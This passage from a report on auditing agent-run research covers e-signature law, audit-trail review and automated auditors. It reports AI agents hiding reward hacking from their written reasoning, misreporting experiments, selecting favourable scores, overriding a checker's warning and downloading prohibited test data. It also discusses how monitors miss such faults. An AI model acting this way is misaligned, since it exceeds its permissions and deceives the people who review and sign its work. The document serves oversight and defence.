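The study compared energies from several calculations, which is valid only if they share the settings that affect the result. The consistency checker issued a warning when some calculations used different numerical controls from others. The supervising agent reviewed the warning, argued that these controls didn't affect the final energies, and proceeded, and its argument went into the record. In the running example, the same kind of check would flag control runs with 6,000 steps and treated runs with 10,000, but the person who signs, rather than an agent, should decide whether to override the warning.

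The checkers also make mistakes. On 145 test cases, some with a deliberate defect, the model DREAMS uses as a judge missed five defects and rejected two valid cases. Wang and colleagues state that the checks don't establish that a result is physically correct.

### When the record differs from what ran

All these systems depend on capturing the work. PROV-AGENT records calls to tools that a programmer has marked. If an agent runs a script directly from the command line instead, the graph will omit the script but may still look complete. A log may also contain the right commit even though the agent edited the code after committing it, or the right file name even though another job has replaced the file.

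An agent's understanding of its own study can also become inaccurate. Rasheed and colleagues describe a weak connection between what happens when an agent uses its tools and how the agent interprets it. In one of their examples, The AI Scientist planned to test several values of a setting, but later revisions of its code effectively tested only one. Its paper still described the full range. The code ran without errors, so an error log would not have revealed the change.

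The most useful way for a company to narrow this gap is to remove the unrecorded routes, so that agents can reach the GPUs only through the scheduler that writes the log. The scheduler should compute the hashes of the code and data itself when a job starts, rather than accept them from the agent.

Next, someone can compare the log with a record from a different source, such as the cluster's usage records. The winning variant has 30 runs and four restarts, which makes 34 job starts. If the usage records show 40, six are missing from the log. Usage records can also reveal a short run, because 6,000 steps take about 36 minutes of GPU time and 10,000 take an hour.

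Finally, the company can rerun a few jobs from the recorded code, data, seed and environment. If a score differs from the original by more than the usual numerical variation, the record is missing something. Each rerun takes an hour on one GPU. A rerun would not reveal that a control had been shortened if the record included the shorter schedule, because it would follow the same schedule.

### Reasoning that leaves out what the agent did

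Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text is often the easiest part of a log to understand. However, it may not explain the agent's behaviour, because training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, meaning the model got a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the course of training, while words associated with them in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without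 mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A reader who relied on the reasoning would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine at first and more than one in three later. The penalty probably caused this change, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

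Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related effect from a KL penalty, a common training technique that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. Models trained with the penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A company that uses another developer's model usually can't find out which penalties the developer used in training.

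The company should still keep the reasoning. Even at the end of Google's run, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An admission is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the agent took no shortcuts. If an agent's reasoning describes the four restarts as routine crash recovery, the researcher should compare the number of training steps the scheduler recorded with the step count stored in the saved models.

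## What a signature states

After comparing the records, the researcher signs the report, and readers need to know what the signature means. On paper, words beside the signature, such as "approved by" or "performed by", usually explain this. In a database, a signature may be only a user code. Section 11.50 of Part 11 therefore requires every signed electronic record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the signature's meaning. All three must appear whenever anyone displays or prints the record.

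The rule gives review, approval, responsibility and authorship as examples of what a signature can mean, but doesn't define them. In ordinary use, an author wrote the report, a reviewer read it critically, an approver allows others to act on it, and a responsible person is accountable for it even if someone else wrote it. In the running example, the agents draft the report, so the researcher can't truthfully sign as its author but could sign in any of the other three roles.

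When the FDA proposed this section, one commenter pointed out that it wouldn't prevent inaccurate entries. The FDA replied that the section was meant to document who signed, when and why, so that individuals could be held responsible. It also refused to accept a user code in place of a name, partly because seeing one's own name emphasises the importance of signing.

### Linking a signature to one record and one person

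Section 11.70 requires each signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can remove, copy or transfer the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". The FDA added that phrase after companies objected that a determined forger could defeat any system. But it rejected their suggestion that office procedures could replace a technical link, because electronic signatures are easy to copy and a record may pass to an organisation with different procedures.

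A digital signature is one way to link a signer to a report. The signing software computes a hash of the report and combines it with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign this exact file. If someone moves the signature to another report or changes one score in the original, the check fails. If the report lists the hashes of its protocol, code and log, changes to those files can be detected too. If an agent corrects even a typing error after the researcher has signed, the researcher has to sign again.

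Sections 11.100 and 11.200 link the signature to a person. Each signature must be unique to one person, and nobody else may ever reuse it. The company must verify the person's identity before issuing a signature, and must certify to the FDA that it intends electronic signatures to be as legally binding as handwritten ones. A signature that doesn't use biometrics such as fingerprints needs at least two components, usually a user code and a password. Someone who signs several records in one continuous session must enter both for the first signature, but later ones need only one component, which must be one that only the signer can use.

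The company must also set up the system so that using another person's signature takes at least two people. For example, someone who finds a colleague's access card on a desk should still need the colleague's password. The FDA reasoned that involving a second person greatly increases the risk of being found out, which deters people from trying.

Some companies wanted to let supervisors replace their subordinates' signatures with their own. The FDA regards this as falsification. A supervisor can overrule the work and sign separately, but both signatures must stay in the record. Someone can also sign on behalf of an absent colleague, using their own signature and a note such as "X for Y".

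### Why an agent cannot sign

Under Part 11, an electronic signature is a set of symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. One commenter wanted organisations to have signatures too. The FDA replied that signatures belong to "individual human beings" and changed "person" to "individual" in the definition, because the law's definition of a person includes organisations. An AI agent isn't a human being either, though the exchange didn't concern software. A company also couldn't apply Part 11's accountability policies to an agent, because it can't discipline a language model.

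Section 11.200 allows only a signature's genuine owner to use it, so a researcher can't authorise an agent to apply the researcher's signature whenever certain checks pass, even though the word "authorises" might seem to permit this. Commenters asked the FDA to refer to "unauthorized" use in a related clause, but the agency refused because that could imply that people may use someone else's signature with permission. The "X for Y" form doesn't allow an agent to sign either, because X must be a person with their own signature.

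If an agent used the researcher's credentials, the record would show the right name, a time and the word "approval", and the digital signature would pass its check. Readers couldn't tell which reports the researcher had signed. The researcher could also disown a bad report by blaming the agent. Commenters on the FDA's rule asked for exceptions for employees whose signatures someone else had misused. The FDA accepted that there would be limits on disciplining people who weren't at fault, but it wrote no exception into the rule, partly to deter people from inventing "mistakes".

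A company could allow this by accident. A researcher may let an agent work in a session that is already logged in, where a saved password is enough to sign. For repeated signings, the FDA wanted the person to stay near the workstation and the system to log out automatically after a short period of inactivity. An agent that keeps working could prevent the automatic log-out. It would be safer to keep agents out of the signing system and require a physical action for each signature, such as touching a hardware key. Section 11.300 also requires companies to detect attempts at unauthorised use and report them urgently to security staff. Companies should treat any attempt by an agent to sign as unauthorised use.

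Makers of laboratory software are adopting the same rule. In *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Buntz (2026) quotes Rob Brown of Sapio Sciences, whose electronic notebook includes an agent called Elain, as saying "you're signing it, not Elain." Brown says the software records what the scientist, the agent and any outside tools each did. Buntz notes that this approach assumes the scientist reviews the work before it matters.

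### The signatures on a GLP report

Section 58.185 of the GLP regulation requires the study director to sign and date the final report, and that date is the study's official completion date. The section doesn't state what the signature means. FDA's *Records and Reports* sets the American text beside the OECD's wording, which is more specific. Under the OECD Principles as revised in 1997, published by OECD (1998), the director signs "to indicate acceptance of responsibility for the validity of the data". The report must also indicate how far the study complied with GLP, so a director can honestly sign for a study that broke some of the rules, as long as the report discloses this.

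A reader can't tell from the signature whether the study director read every animal's record or only the summary tables. OECD guidance requires the study's records to show what kinds of review the director did and how often, but a reader of the report may never see those records. The guidance leaves the director's legal liability to national law.

Other scientists sign for their own parts of the study, and the final report must include their signed and dated reports. A pathologist signs for the diagnosis of the tissues but not for how the study director uses it. FDA's *1981 Questions Answers Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1981) counts the pathologist's signed report as raw data, along with the sheets on which assistants recorded the dissections. It doesn't count the pathologist's interim notes, so the pathologist's opinion can change until the signature fixes it in the record.

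The FDA has enforced this requirement. Contract Pharma, a trade magazine, reported that in one year the FDA cited at least three contract laboratories for a lack of accountability because they had prepared final reports from contributors' unsigned drafts. In the running example, an agent's statistical analysis is like one of those drafts until a qualified person checks it and signs for it.

The quality assurance unit signs a statement giving the dates when it inspected the study and reported its findings to management and the study director. The American rule requires only these dates in the statement, although the unit must separately check that the reported results reflect the raw data. Under the OECD Principles, the statement also confirms that the results reflect the raw data. Guidance from OECD (2022) recommends that the unit sign only if it can support the study director's claim of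 compliance, and only after making sure that the final report properly addresses any problems the unit found. The unit's signature doesn't mean that the study's question was sensible or that its conclusion is right.

British guidance offers a useful model for signing after a partial check. UK GLPMA (2022), the country's GLP monitoring authority, requires a statement about one phase of a study to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. If the quality assurance unit inspected a routine process, it must name the activity, such as "dosing", rather than write "study conduct". The study director's statement of compliance is valid only if the unit's statement is in place before the director signs.

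### Notebook witnesses and patent law

Outside GLP, American patent law strongly influenced how researchers signed their notebooks. A traditional laboratory notebook is bound and has numbered pages, so a missing or added page is easy to notice. Scientists date their entries and keep mistakes legible, as GLP also requires, and they draw a line through unused space. A colleague then signs and dates the page, usually under the words "read and understood". This witness should know enough to follow the entry but should not be one of the inventors.

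The witness mattered because, for applications filed before 16 March 2013, the United States generally gave a patent to the first person to invent something. An inventor who applied second could therefore win by proving an earlier date of invention. Courts didn't accept the inventor's word alone, even if a co-inventor supported it, because anyone with a valuable patent at stake has a reason to remember events favourably. They required corroboration, meaning supporting evidence from a source independent of the inventors.

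In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases considered statements from witnesses who had read and understood pages of an inventor's notebook. The court held that these statements showed only that the pages existed on a certain date. They did not corroborate what the inventor had written there, and Hahn lost.

The same court decided *Medichem v. Rolabo* (2006), a dispute over a process for making the allergy drug loratadine. To show it had carried out the process first, Medichem relied partly on the notebook of a chemist who was not one of the inventors. Nobody had witnessed the notebook, and the chemist didn't testify. The court gave the notebook very little weight and overturned a ruling that Medichem had been first.

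The America Invents Act replaced this system for applications filed on or after 16 March 2013. When two people independently invent the same thing, priority now generally goes to the first to file, so proof of an earlier invention date rarely determines who gets it. Corroboration still matters for older patents, disputes over who the inventors were, and claims that an applicant took someone else's idea. But most laboratories no longer have the main legal reason for routine witnessing, and many have relaxed or dropped the practice.

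The distinction in *Hahn v. Wong* also applies to agents' logs. A hash stored with an outside service dates an entry more reliably than a colleague who signs a stack of pages every Friday, but neither shows that the entry is true. If the log records 10,000 training steps for a run that had fewer, a colleague can still truthfully sign "read and understood" under that entry. To vouch for the number, the colleague would have to check the step count stored in the saved model.

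Unlike a hash, a witness who understood an entry can explain it later. Witnessing could be worthwhile for a few important decisions, such as excluding a run from the analysis, but not for all 60,000 events in a 30-run study.

### An attestation for the running example

An attestation is a signed statement that specified facts are true. In an agent-run study, it should separate what the researcher personally checked from what they accepted on other grounds. The form below uses example details for the 30-run confirmation of variant 14, in which eight runs crashed and restarted.

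| Statement | Linked evidence |
|---|---|
| I approved the plan before any run started | Protocol hash, signed Monday at 16:10; first job started at 18:00 |
| I examined these records: all eight restarts, and the step counts in all 30 saved models. Every model trained for 10,000 steps | Log entries for the restarts; table of step counts |
| I re-ran this result: treated run 4, control run 9 and the final calculation. Both scores matched the originals to within 0.1 points | Job numbers; original and repeated scores |
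| I relied on a colleague for this part: writing and checking the test questions | The colleague's signed report |
| I did not check these parts: the agents' written reasoning, the training code that all 30 runs share, and performance on larger models | The same list on the report's first page |
| I accept responsibility for the report, which concludes that the variant raised the average score on the named test by 2.6 points for this base model | Hash of the final report |

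The researcher signed the plan on Monday, so the form only has to link to that signature. One more signature can cover the rest. The FDA has accepted a similar arrangement under its drug manufacturing rules, where a laboratory worker can sign once for a group of tests if the record clearly shows that the signature means the worker performed all of them.

A single "Approve" button would also satisfy the FDA's section 11.50 if the record showed the researcher's name, the time and the word "approval". The form is more useful than the button when something goes wrong. Suppose four of the control models had trained for only 6,000 steps. If the researcher had pressed the button, nobody could tell from the signature whether they had missed the problem or never looked for it. On the form, the researcher has stated that every model trained for 10,000 steps, and a colleague could quickly show that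 this is false. If the step counts were on the unchecked list instead, a manager would know to have someone compare them before relying on the result.

A researcher can accept responsibility for a report while listing parts of it that nobody checked, but needs another good reason for confidence in each of those parts, such as the use of a program that colleagues have tested. Without one, the researcher has to narrow the conclusion. GLP study directors also answer for specialists' work, but they can rely on reports the specialists signed.

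The form narrows the conclusion to this base model, so the researcher didn't have to test larger ones. The agents' reasoning matters less here because the step counts and scores come from other records. The shared training code is a more serious gap because it could contain a fault that favours the treated models, and re-running it would repeat the fault. A manager who needs more certainty should ask someone to check the code first.

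### Whether more statements mean more unread boxes

In 1997 the FDA was concerned that people might take electronic signatures less seriously than handwritten ones. Someone who presses one button without reading may tick six boxes just as quickly, which would be worse because the company would then have detailed false statements on file. A researcher who signed a study every working day would see the same six statements about 20 times a month and would probably stop reading them.

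The company can reduce this risk by making "not checked" the default. The software would list every item in the protocol as unchecked and change an item's status only when there was evidence to attach. For example, the researcher could state "I re-ran this result" only after a repeat job had finished. A researcher who did nothing would then sign a true statement that nobody had checked anything. Because the list would come from the protocol, it would also include items the researcher might not have thought of.

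For the most important checks, the researcher could enter a finding, such as the lowest step count among the 30 models, instead of ticking a box. A researcher who hadn't looked would have to guess or ask an agent, so the software should keep agents from filling in these fields. Even then, a correct number shows that the researcher found it but not that they understood what it meant for the comparison.

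How managers respond to unchecked items probably matters more than the form's design. If they reject every report that lists one, researchers will learn to leave the list empty. Managers should accept an honest list and decide whether the checks that were done are enough for their planned use of the result. A report with unchecked training code might justify another experiment but not a change to how the company trains its next model.

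## Reviewing long audit trails

The attestation for the 30-run study lists the records the researcher examined. Those can only be a small part of the log, because 30 runs produce about 60,000 events, and reading them all would take 83 hours even at five seconds each. The agents produced the 1.2 million events from the original 600 runs in six hours, but reading them at the same rate would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly ten months of full-time work.

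Rasheed and colleagues would not call such a study auditable. Under their definition, an independent reviewer must be able to verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce, without repeating experiments or piecing the reasoning together from logs. Ruling out repeated experiments seems too strict for machine learning, where retraining four shortened controls takes four GPU-hours. Their objection to relying on logs is much stronger, and drug regulators have faced the same problem.

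### What regulators expect

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance for drug manufacturers, compares reviewing an audit trail to checking the crossed-out figures on a paper record. Under the guidance, whoever reviews a record should also review the trail of changes to it. In a factory, this includes the quality unit, which must review and approve all production records.

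If a regulation says when data must be reviewed, such as before a batch is released, the audit trail must be reviewed on the same schedule. Otherwise the company sets the schedule through a risk assessment, which should consider how critical the data are, what controls protect them and the possible effect on the product. A risk-based schedule may suit logs of an instrument's operating status, communications and alerts, among others. The FDA also expects companies to record, investigate and justify aborted instrument runs, which are the nearest equivalent to crashed training runs.

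This guidance isn't binding, and it covers GMP. For GLP laboratories, OECD's *GLP Data Integrity* (2021), known as document 22, advises choosing controls according to the data's risks, importance and life cycle. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, led the drafting, according to its *Updated data integrity requirements for GLP Monitoring Programme members* (2021). Document 22 permits review by exception, in which people review only records that preset rules flag as unusual. According to Schumacher, in *GLP*, the reviewers need sufficient expertise and access to the system. The audit trail must also show when it has been switched off, because the rules can't flag entries that were never recorded.

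The 2011 version of Annex 11, the part of Europe's GMP guide that covers computerised systems, requires companies to review audit trails regularly. It is now being revised. EMA's inspectors and PIC/S wrote the new draft and took comments from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to *Annex 11 Draft*. By April 2026 they had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer, Paris reported. The inspectors' work plan set a target of the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. The revision was still in progress on 25 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, so the 2011 version still applies in December 2026.

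### Limiting review to high-impact data

None of these documents tells a laboratory which entries to open on a particular morning. The IQ Consortium, an international association of drug companies, has a working group that proposed a method for deciding. Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Harmonized Approach to Performing a Risk-Based Audit Trail Review* (2022) describes it for data from analytical instruments, under both GMP and GLP. In outline, a company takes these steps:

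1. It decides whether the data have a high impact. At a minimum, these include tests for releasing a product, clinical stability tests and checks that equipment is clean. In an informal poll, IQ's member companies also gave GLP studies a higher rating than work such as method validation.
2. It blocks unwanted changes where the software allows. If nobody can delete a file, nobody has to search the trail for deletions.
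3. Where it can't block a change, it searches the trail for that change. The group's list includes altered test settings, altered data processing, deleted data, unexplained repeats, and changes to the order or identity of samples.
4. If it can neither block nor detect a change, it asks quality and computing staff whether the system is suitable for regulated work or needs some other control.

The company also checks periodically whether anyone has changed the system itself, for example by turning off the audit trail or moving the data to another folder. It decides how often to review a trail based on how likely a problem is, and can adjust the frequency as it gains experience.

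This method would work well in the running example. If the scheduler locked the training length, the researcher would only need to confirm that the lock had stayed on. Without a lock, the shortened controls would count as altered test settings and the restarts as repeats. However, the group's members worked for companies that would have to do the reviewing, and their article gives no figures on how many faults the method finds or misses.

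### What quality staff do in practice

The Japan Society of Quality Assurance (JSQA) asked GLP laboratories and quality assurance organisations how they handle audit trails. Its report, *Status of Data Integrity (DI) Implementation at GLP Facilities in Various Countries* (June 2026), covers 63 responses from about 116 organisations. One response combined the answers of 54 organisations in China, for which JSQA later obtained more detailed data. Most of the other organisations belonged to quality assurance societies in the United States, France, South Korea, Germany and Britain.

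JSQA asked laboratories whether all, some or none of their equipment had an audit trail, and the most common answer was "some". The survey doesn't show how many instruments lack one. Most laboratories that had equipment without an audit trail had no plans to replace it. Several cited the cost, while others pointed out that a centrifuge doesn't need an audit trail or that manufacturers design MRI and CT scanners for hospitals. Laboratories mostly compensate by recording who used the instrument and when, and by restricting access to the data.

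Quality staff look at audit trails most often when they inspect a particular study, less often when they inspect a whole facility, and less often still when they inspect a process. Some respondents look at the trail during the audit of the final report. For an agent-run study, that would be too late to stop a bad restart but early enough to redo it before anyone signs.

The written replies show how difficult it is to review audit trails. One British respondent checks only part of the trail, "since some can be very long", and concentrates on following a single run or sample. Another wrote that quality staff take a sample, while the study director must review the whole trail and sign to confirm it. A German respondent found the review complex, and often possible only with the laboratory's help, because trails record everything. A respondent in South Korea worried that reviewers might not know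 enough about the instruments to investigate fully. Two German respondents hadn't yet checked audit trails or decided how to.

A review is less independent when the laboratory helps with it, because the people under review explain what the entries mean. A researcher who asked the agents to interpret their own log would have the same problem.

The survey's sample is small and self-selected, and almost half of the organisations are in China. Laboratories that neglect their audit trails may have been less likely to reply. The answers describe procedures but include no count of the faults that reviewers found. The survey is therefore good evidence that some laboratories sample their trails and struggle to read them, but weak evidence of how common this is.

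### What a random sample can find

If a fraction *p* of the entries in a long log are faulty, a random sample of *n* entries has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of including at least one of them. With 1 percent of entries faulty and a sample of 299,

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95 percent.

Reading a sample of 299 entries takes about 25 minutes, and the result is almost the same for a log of 60,000 entries as for one of 1.2 million. Sampling therefore works well for widespread faults. For example, if the clock on one of the cluster's 100 machines were wrong, about 1 percent of the entries would have the wrong time.

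Sampling works very badly for rare faults. If a single entry among 1.2 million has been altered, the same sample of 299 entries has about a 0.025 percent chance of including it (299 divided by 1.2 million). The table applies this calculation to the winning variant's first 30 runs, in which four log entries record the shortened restarts. The calculation assumes the reviewer recognises a fault on seeing it.

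| What the reviewer reads | Time | Chance of finding a shortened control |
|---|---|---|
| 299 of the 60,000 entries | 25 minutes | 2% |
| 31,600 of the 60,000 entries | 44 hours | 95% |
| Final step count of 3 runs out of 30 | Under a minute | 36% |
| Final step count of all 30 runs | A few minutes | 100% |

The third row resembles a British procedure, described in the JSQA survey, that covers about 10 percent of runs. Choosing the right field to check helps far more than reading more entries. Once software has listed the step counts, there is no reason to sample them.

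A clean sample can also leave many faults undetected. If the researcher finds no faults in 299 entries from the full log, they can reasonably conclude that probably fewer than 1 percent of all entries are faulty, but that could still mean nearly 12,000 faulty entries.

At five seconds per entry, the ten-minute check assumed in earlier sections covers only 120 of the 2,000 entries in each run. Whether that is enough depends on how the researcher chooses the 120.

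### What targeted rules add and miss

Software can choose many of the entries to review. Technology Networks' *Audit Trail Requirements for a Digitalized Regulated Laboratory* argues for applications that automatically identify potential problems in audit trails. Some laboratories in the JSQA survey already do a simple version of this by searching for words such as "delete", "abort" and "manual integration". A company running agents could use more specific rules.

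| Rule | What it would find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any action outside an agent's delegation | The four shortened restarts | A change that the delegation allowed by mistake |
| Compare every recorded setting in treated and control runs | Differences that nobody expected | A fault that affects both groups equally |
| Flag deleted, overwritten or excluded runs | Failures that the agents discarded | Runs on a computer outside the cluster |
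| Flag scores far from the rest of their group | A damaged score file | A small shift in all the control scores |

Comparing settings is probably the most useful rule, because whoever writes it doesn't have to guess which setting will go wrong. Comparisons also reveal patterns that a single entry can't show, such as the drug-factory tool's low ratings for one packaging site, which Pharmaceutical Online described.

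Rules can also flag too much. If they wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the full log, the researcher would have to examine 1,200 false alarms, which would take 40 hours at two minutes each. The researcher might start dismissing alarms unread, or ask an agent to loosen the rules. The company should record every change to a rule, along with the entries that the old version would have flagged.

*VeriLoop* (2026) combines rule checks with a separate AI auditor. The rule checks take milliseconds and don't use a model. They can block a draft report and identify the file and line at fault. The auditor, which can read but not edit, then examines frozen copies of the original records. Running the rule checks first makes sense because simple tasks, such as comparing two step counts, don't require a language model.

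Some of VeriLoop's rules check only the form of a report. One rule, for studies with three or more seeds, checks for a confidence interval, a plus-or-minus sign or a p-value. It would accept an interval that an agent had calculated from the four shortened controls. A user can override a failed check by entering a name and a written reason, but the software doesn't verify either, so the researcher should read every override.

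### Testing automated auditors

Language models can look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. The strongest evidence on how well they do this comes from *DiscoveryAgent*, published in November 2026. The paper tested whether an auditor could find false claims in research reports by checking them against the records. The test used three systems that had each built a classifier for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent itself, another AI research system called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent.

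The developers took 50 claims from each system's report and made 25 of them false, for example by inflating a result, changing a sample size or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The developers measured its performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the auditor finds most of the false claims and most of the claims it flags are in fact false.

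The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records, which link every query to its results and code. It scored lower with the records from Kosmos and the coding agent. When it had only the reports, its scores fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. The errors that auditors missed help explain why good records mattered so much.

| Records | False claim | Audits that caught it |
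|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: 50 bundles of notebooks and outputs | Data coverage in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare types of star cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 |
| Coding agent: one folder of logs, code and outputs | Inflated scores for rare types of star | 7 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Removed a warning that the same data had served to choose and to evaluate the model | 0 of 3 |

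The evidence was available in every case, but the Kosmos summary pointed to another file for the true coverage, and the evidence for the coding agent's missing warning was spread across several experiments. The three reports contained different claims, so some of the false ones may have been harder to spot. The developers had other models rate the difficulty of the claims without knowing which system each came from. DiscoveryAgent's records still had an advantage when the claims were equally difficult.

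The score of 0.965 would be much lower in ordinary use, because half the claims in the test were false. Suppose an auditor catches 96.5 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5 percent of true ones, which would produce that score in the test. If only ten claims in 1,000 were false, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 35 true claims. Only about one in five flagged claims would be false, so someone would still have to investigate each one.

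The test also put all the errors in the reports and left the records correct. In the running example, the report might not mention training length, so the auditor would have no false claim to check. The company could fix this by requiring every report to state the number of training steps in each group.

### People working with an auditor

The DiscoveryAgent team also tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors. They gave eight machine-learning researchers a paper containing 36 deliberate errors and asked them to find problems within an hour. Four had only the paper and code and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the research records and an AI auditor they could question.

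| Average per person | Paper and code | With records and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Deliberate errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

That is a large difference, though only a rough estimate with four people in each group. The experiment also can't separate the value of the auditor from that of the extra records. Even with both, the average researcher missed about 90 percent of the errors. The team had already removed the easiest errors, so people might find a larger share in an ordinary paper. But an hour with a good auditor isn't enough to justify signing off a paper as error-free.

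Participants sometimes corrected the auditor. One disputed an alleged statistical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the auditor withdrew the accusation.

The auditors also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein task, which its instructions prohibited. An auditor used the records to trace the agent's cached predictions to the download and identify the round in which it happened. The team then used the records to restore the project to an earlier point, blocked the source and repeated the later work.

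### Google's audit of 75 papers

CoE Audit, short for Chain-of-Evidence, is Google's method for checking a finished paper against its code, results and references. Meng and colleagues applied it to 75 papers by five AI research systems, including Google's own. It makes four checks:

- It re-runs the submitted program and compares the score with the one in the paper. Of the 60 papers it could check this way, 42 matched.
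- It looks for programs that break the rules of the task, such as by exploiting the scoring software. It counted 11 of 75.
- It searches academic databases for every reference. Of 1,115 references, 66 did not exist.
- It compares the description of the method with the code. They agreed in 39 of 75 papers.

Ten of the 11 rule violations came from The AI Scientist v2, mostly because its design didn't suit the tasks. Meng and colleagues advise excluding it when comparing the results on rules and methods. Descriptions matched the code in 34 of the 60 papers from the other four systems.

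Re-running the programs exposed selective reporting, which a signer should worry about. One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, but the submitted program scored 22.79. Four of the system's seven mismatches arose this way, because the model that wrote the papers had access to the results of every stage and selected a favourable one.

The checks that rely on a language model's judgment are less certain. The audit counted one violation in which a program shuffled values between columns to inflate its score. Another system did the same thing, but the audit didn't count it because only two of five judgments flagged it, and a majority was required. People verified the problems that the first three checks flagged, which removes false alarms but can't show how many problems those checks missed.

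In the running example, CoE Audit's first check would miss the shortened controls, as any rerun from the recorded settings would. The comparison of method and code might catch them, provided the report said all the models had trained for the same time.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

An auditor is less useful if it shares the experimenter's blind spots. Suppose two auditors each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If they always miss the same ones, the extra auditor changes nothing and 10 percent remain. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the share that both miss is

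0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent.

Asking one model five times and taking a majority vote has the same limitation. It reduces random mistakes, but a model that consistently accepts a bad argument will accept it in most of the votes. In the running example, an agent might argue that models learn little in the last 4,000 steps, so the shorter schedule doesn't matter. An auditor built on the same model may accept that argument for the same reasons.

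The DiscoveryAgent team used OpenAI models as auditors partly to avoid this, since Claude models had directed the original research and inserted the false claims. The team didn't run the same test with a Claude auditor, so their results don't show how much using another company's models helped. Models from different companies may still share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

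A reviewer can be strict even when it uses the same model as the system whose work it reviews. Meng and colleagues also had an automated reviewer based on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the 75 papers, all from systems running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it accepted only nine. But a strict reviewer can still miss a particular fault every time, and its acceptance rate wouldn't show that.

A company should therefore use an auditor from another developer where it can, and have the auditor examine the settings and scores before reading the agents' explanations. It should also keep the simple rules, because an agent's explanation can't change the result when a program compares 6,000 with 10,000.

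### What a person still has to read

An audit trail can be accurate even when the research it records contains errors. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. The code did what the agent intended, but the families made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. In another project, an economist repeatedly had to stop the system from drawing causal conclusions in a study meant only to describe patterns. An auditor may point out such choices, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether they are acceptable.

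For the 30-run confirmation with eight restarts, the five hours allowed for review could go as follows.

| What the researcher reads | Time |
|---|---|
| All eight restarts, at ten minutes each | 80 minutes |
| One complete run, at five seconds an entry | 167 minutes |
| 299 random entries that no rule flagged | 25 minutes |
| The comparison of settings, and the report's main claims | 28 minutes |

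Reading the complete run takes more than half the time, but it is the best chance to notice something that nobody thought to write a rule for. The software should choose the run at random after all 30 have finished, so that no agent can prepare one for inspection. If the auditor raises many accusations, the researcher will need more than five hours and shouldn't skip the restarts to save time.

The company also needs evidence that its reviewers are reliable. The FDA asks for this in its guidance on the review of audit trails. Similarly, under the draft Annex 22, which covers AI in factories, a company that tests a model less because a person will check its output should monitor that person's performance like any other manual work. Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, considers this the harder part because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that people review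 consistently.

One way to estimate how many faults reviewers miss is to have two people review the same study separately. Suppose one finds six faults, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists, so together they have found eight. The second person found half of the first person's faults. If they worked independently, this suggests that the second person's five faults are about half of the total, so there are about ten faults and both reviewers missed two. If the reviewers tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

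## Independent checks inside and outside the laboratory

Two people who review the same study can miss the same fault, and both may want the study to succeed. GLP therefore adds a check by people who have no part in the study, then another by the government. AI companies began admitting outside evaluators to their offices in 2026, but those evaluators do a different job.

### The quality assurance unit

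Section 58.35 of the GLP regulation requires every laboratory to have a quality assurance unit, which monitors each study and tells management whether the study follows the rules. The unit can be a department or one person, but never the study director. For any given study, FDA requires the unit's staff to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and carry out the work.

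The words "for any given study" allow a scientist to inspect a colleague's study while running another. OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) permits this in small laboratories if the study belongs to another department and has no link to the inspector's own studies, and if the inspector reports directly to management. The OECD also rules out any hierarchical link between the inspector and the person inspected, in either direction. Someone who inspects their boss's study may hesitate to report a problem, and a boss who inspects a subordinate's study may be checking their own instructions. Managers can't inspect studies either, because they decide what resources each study gets.

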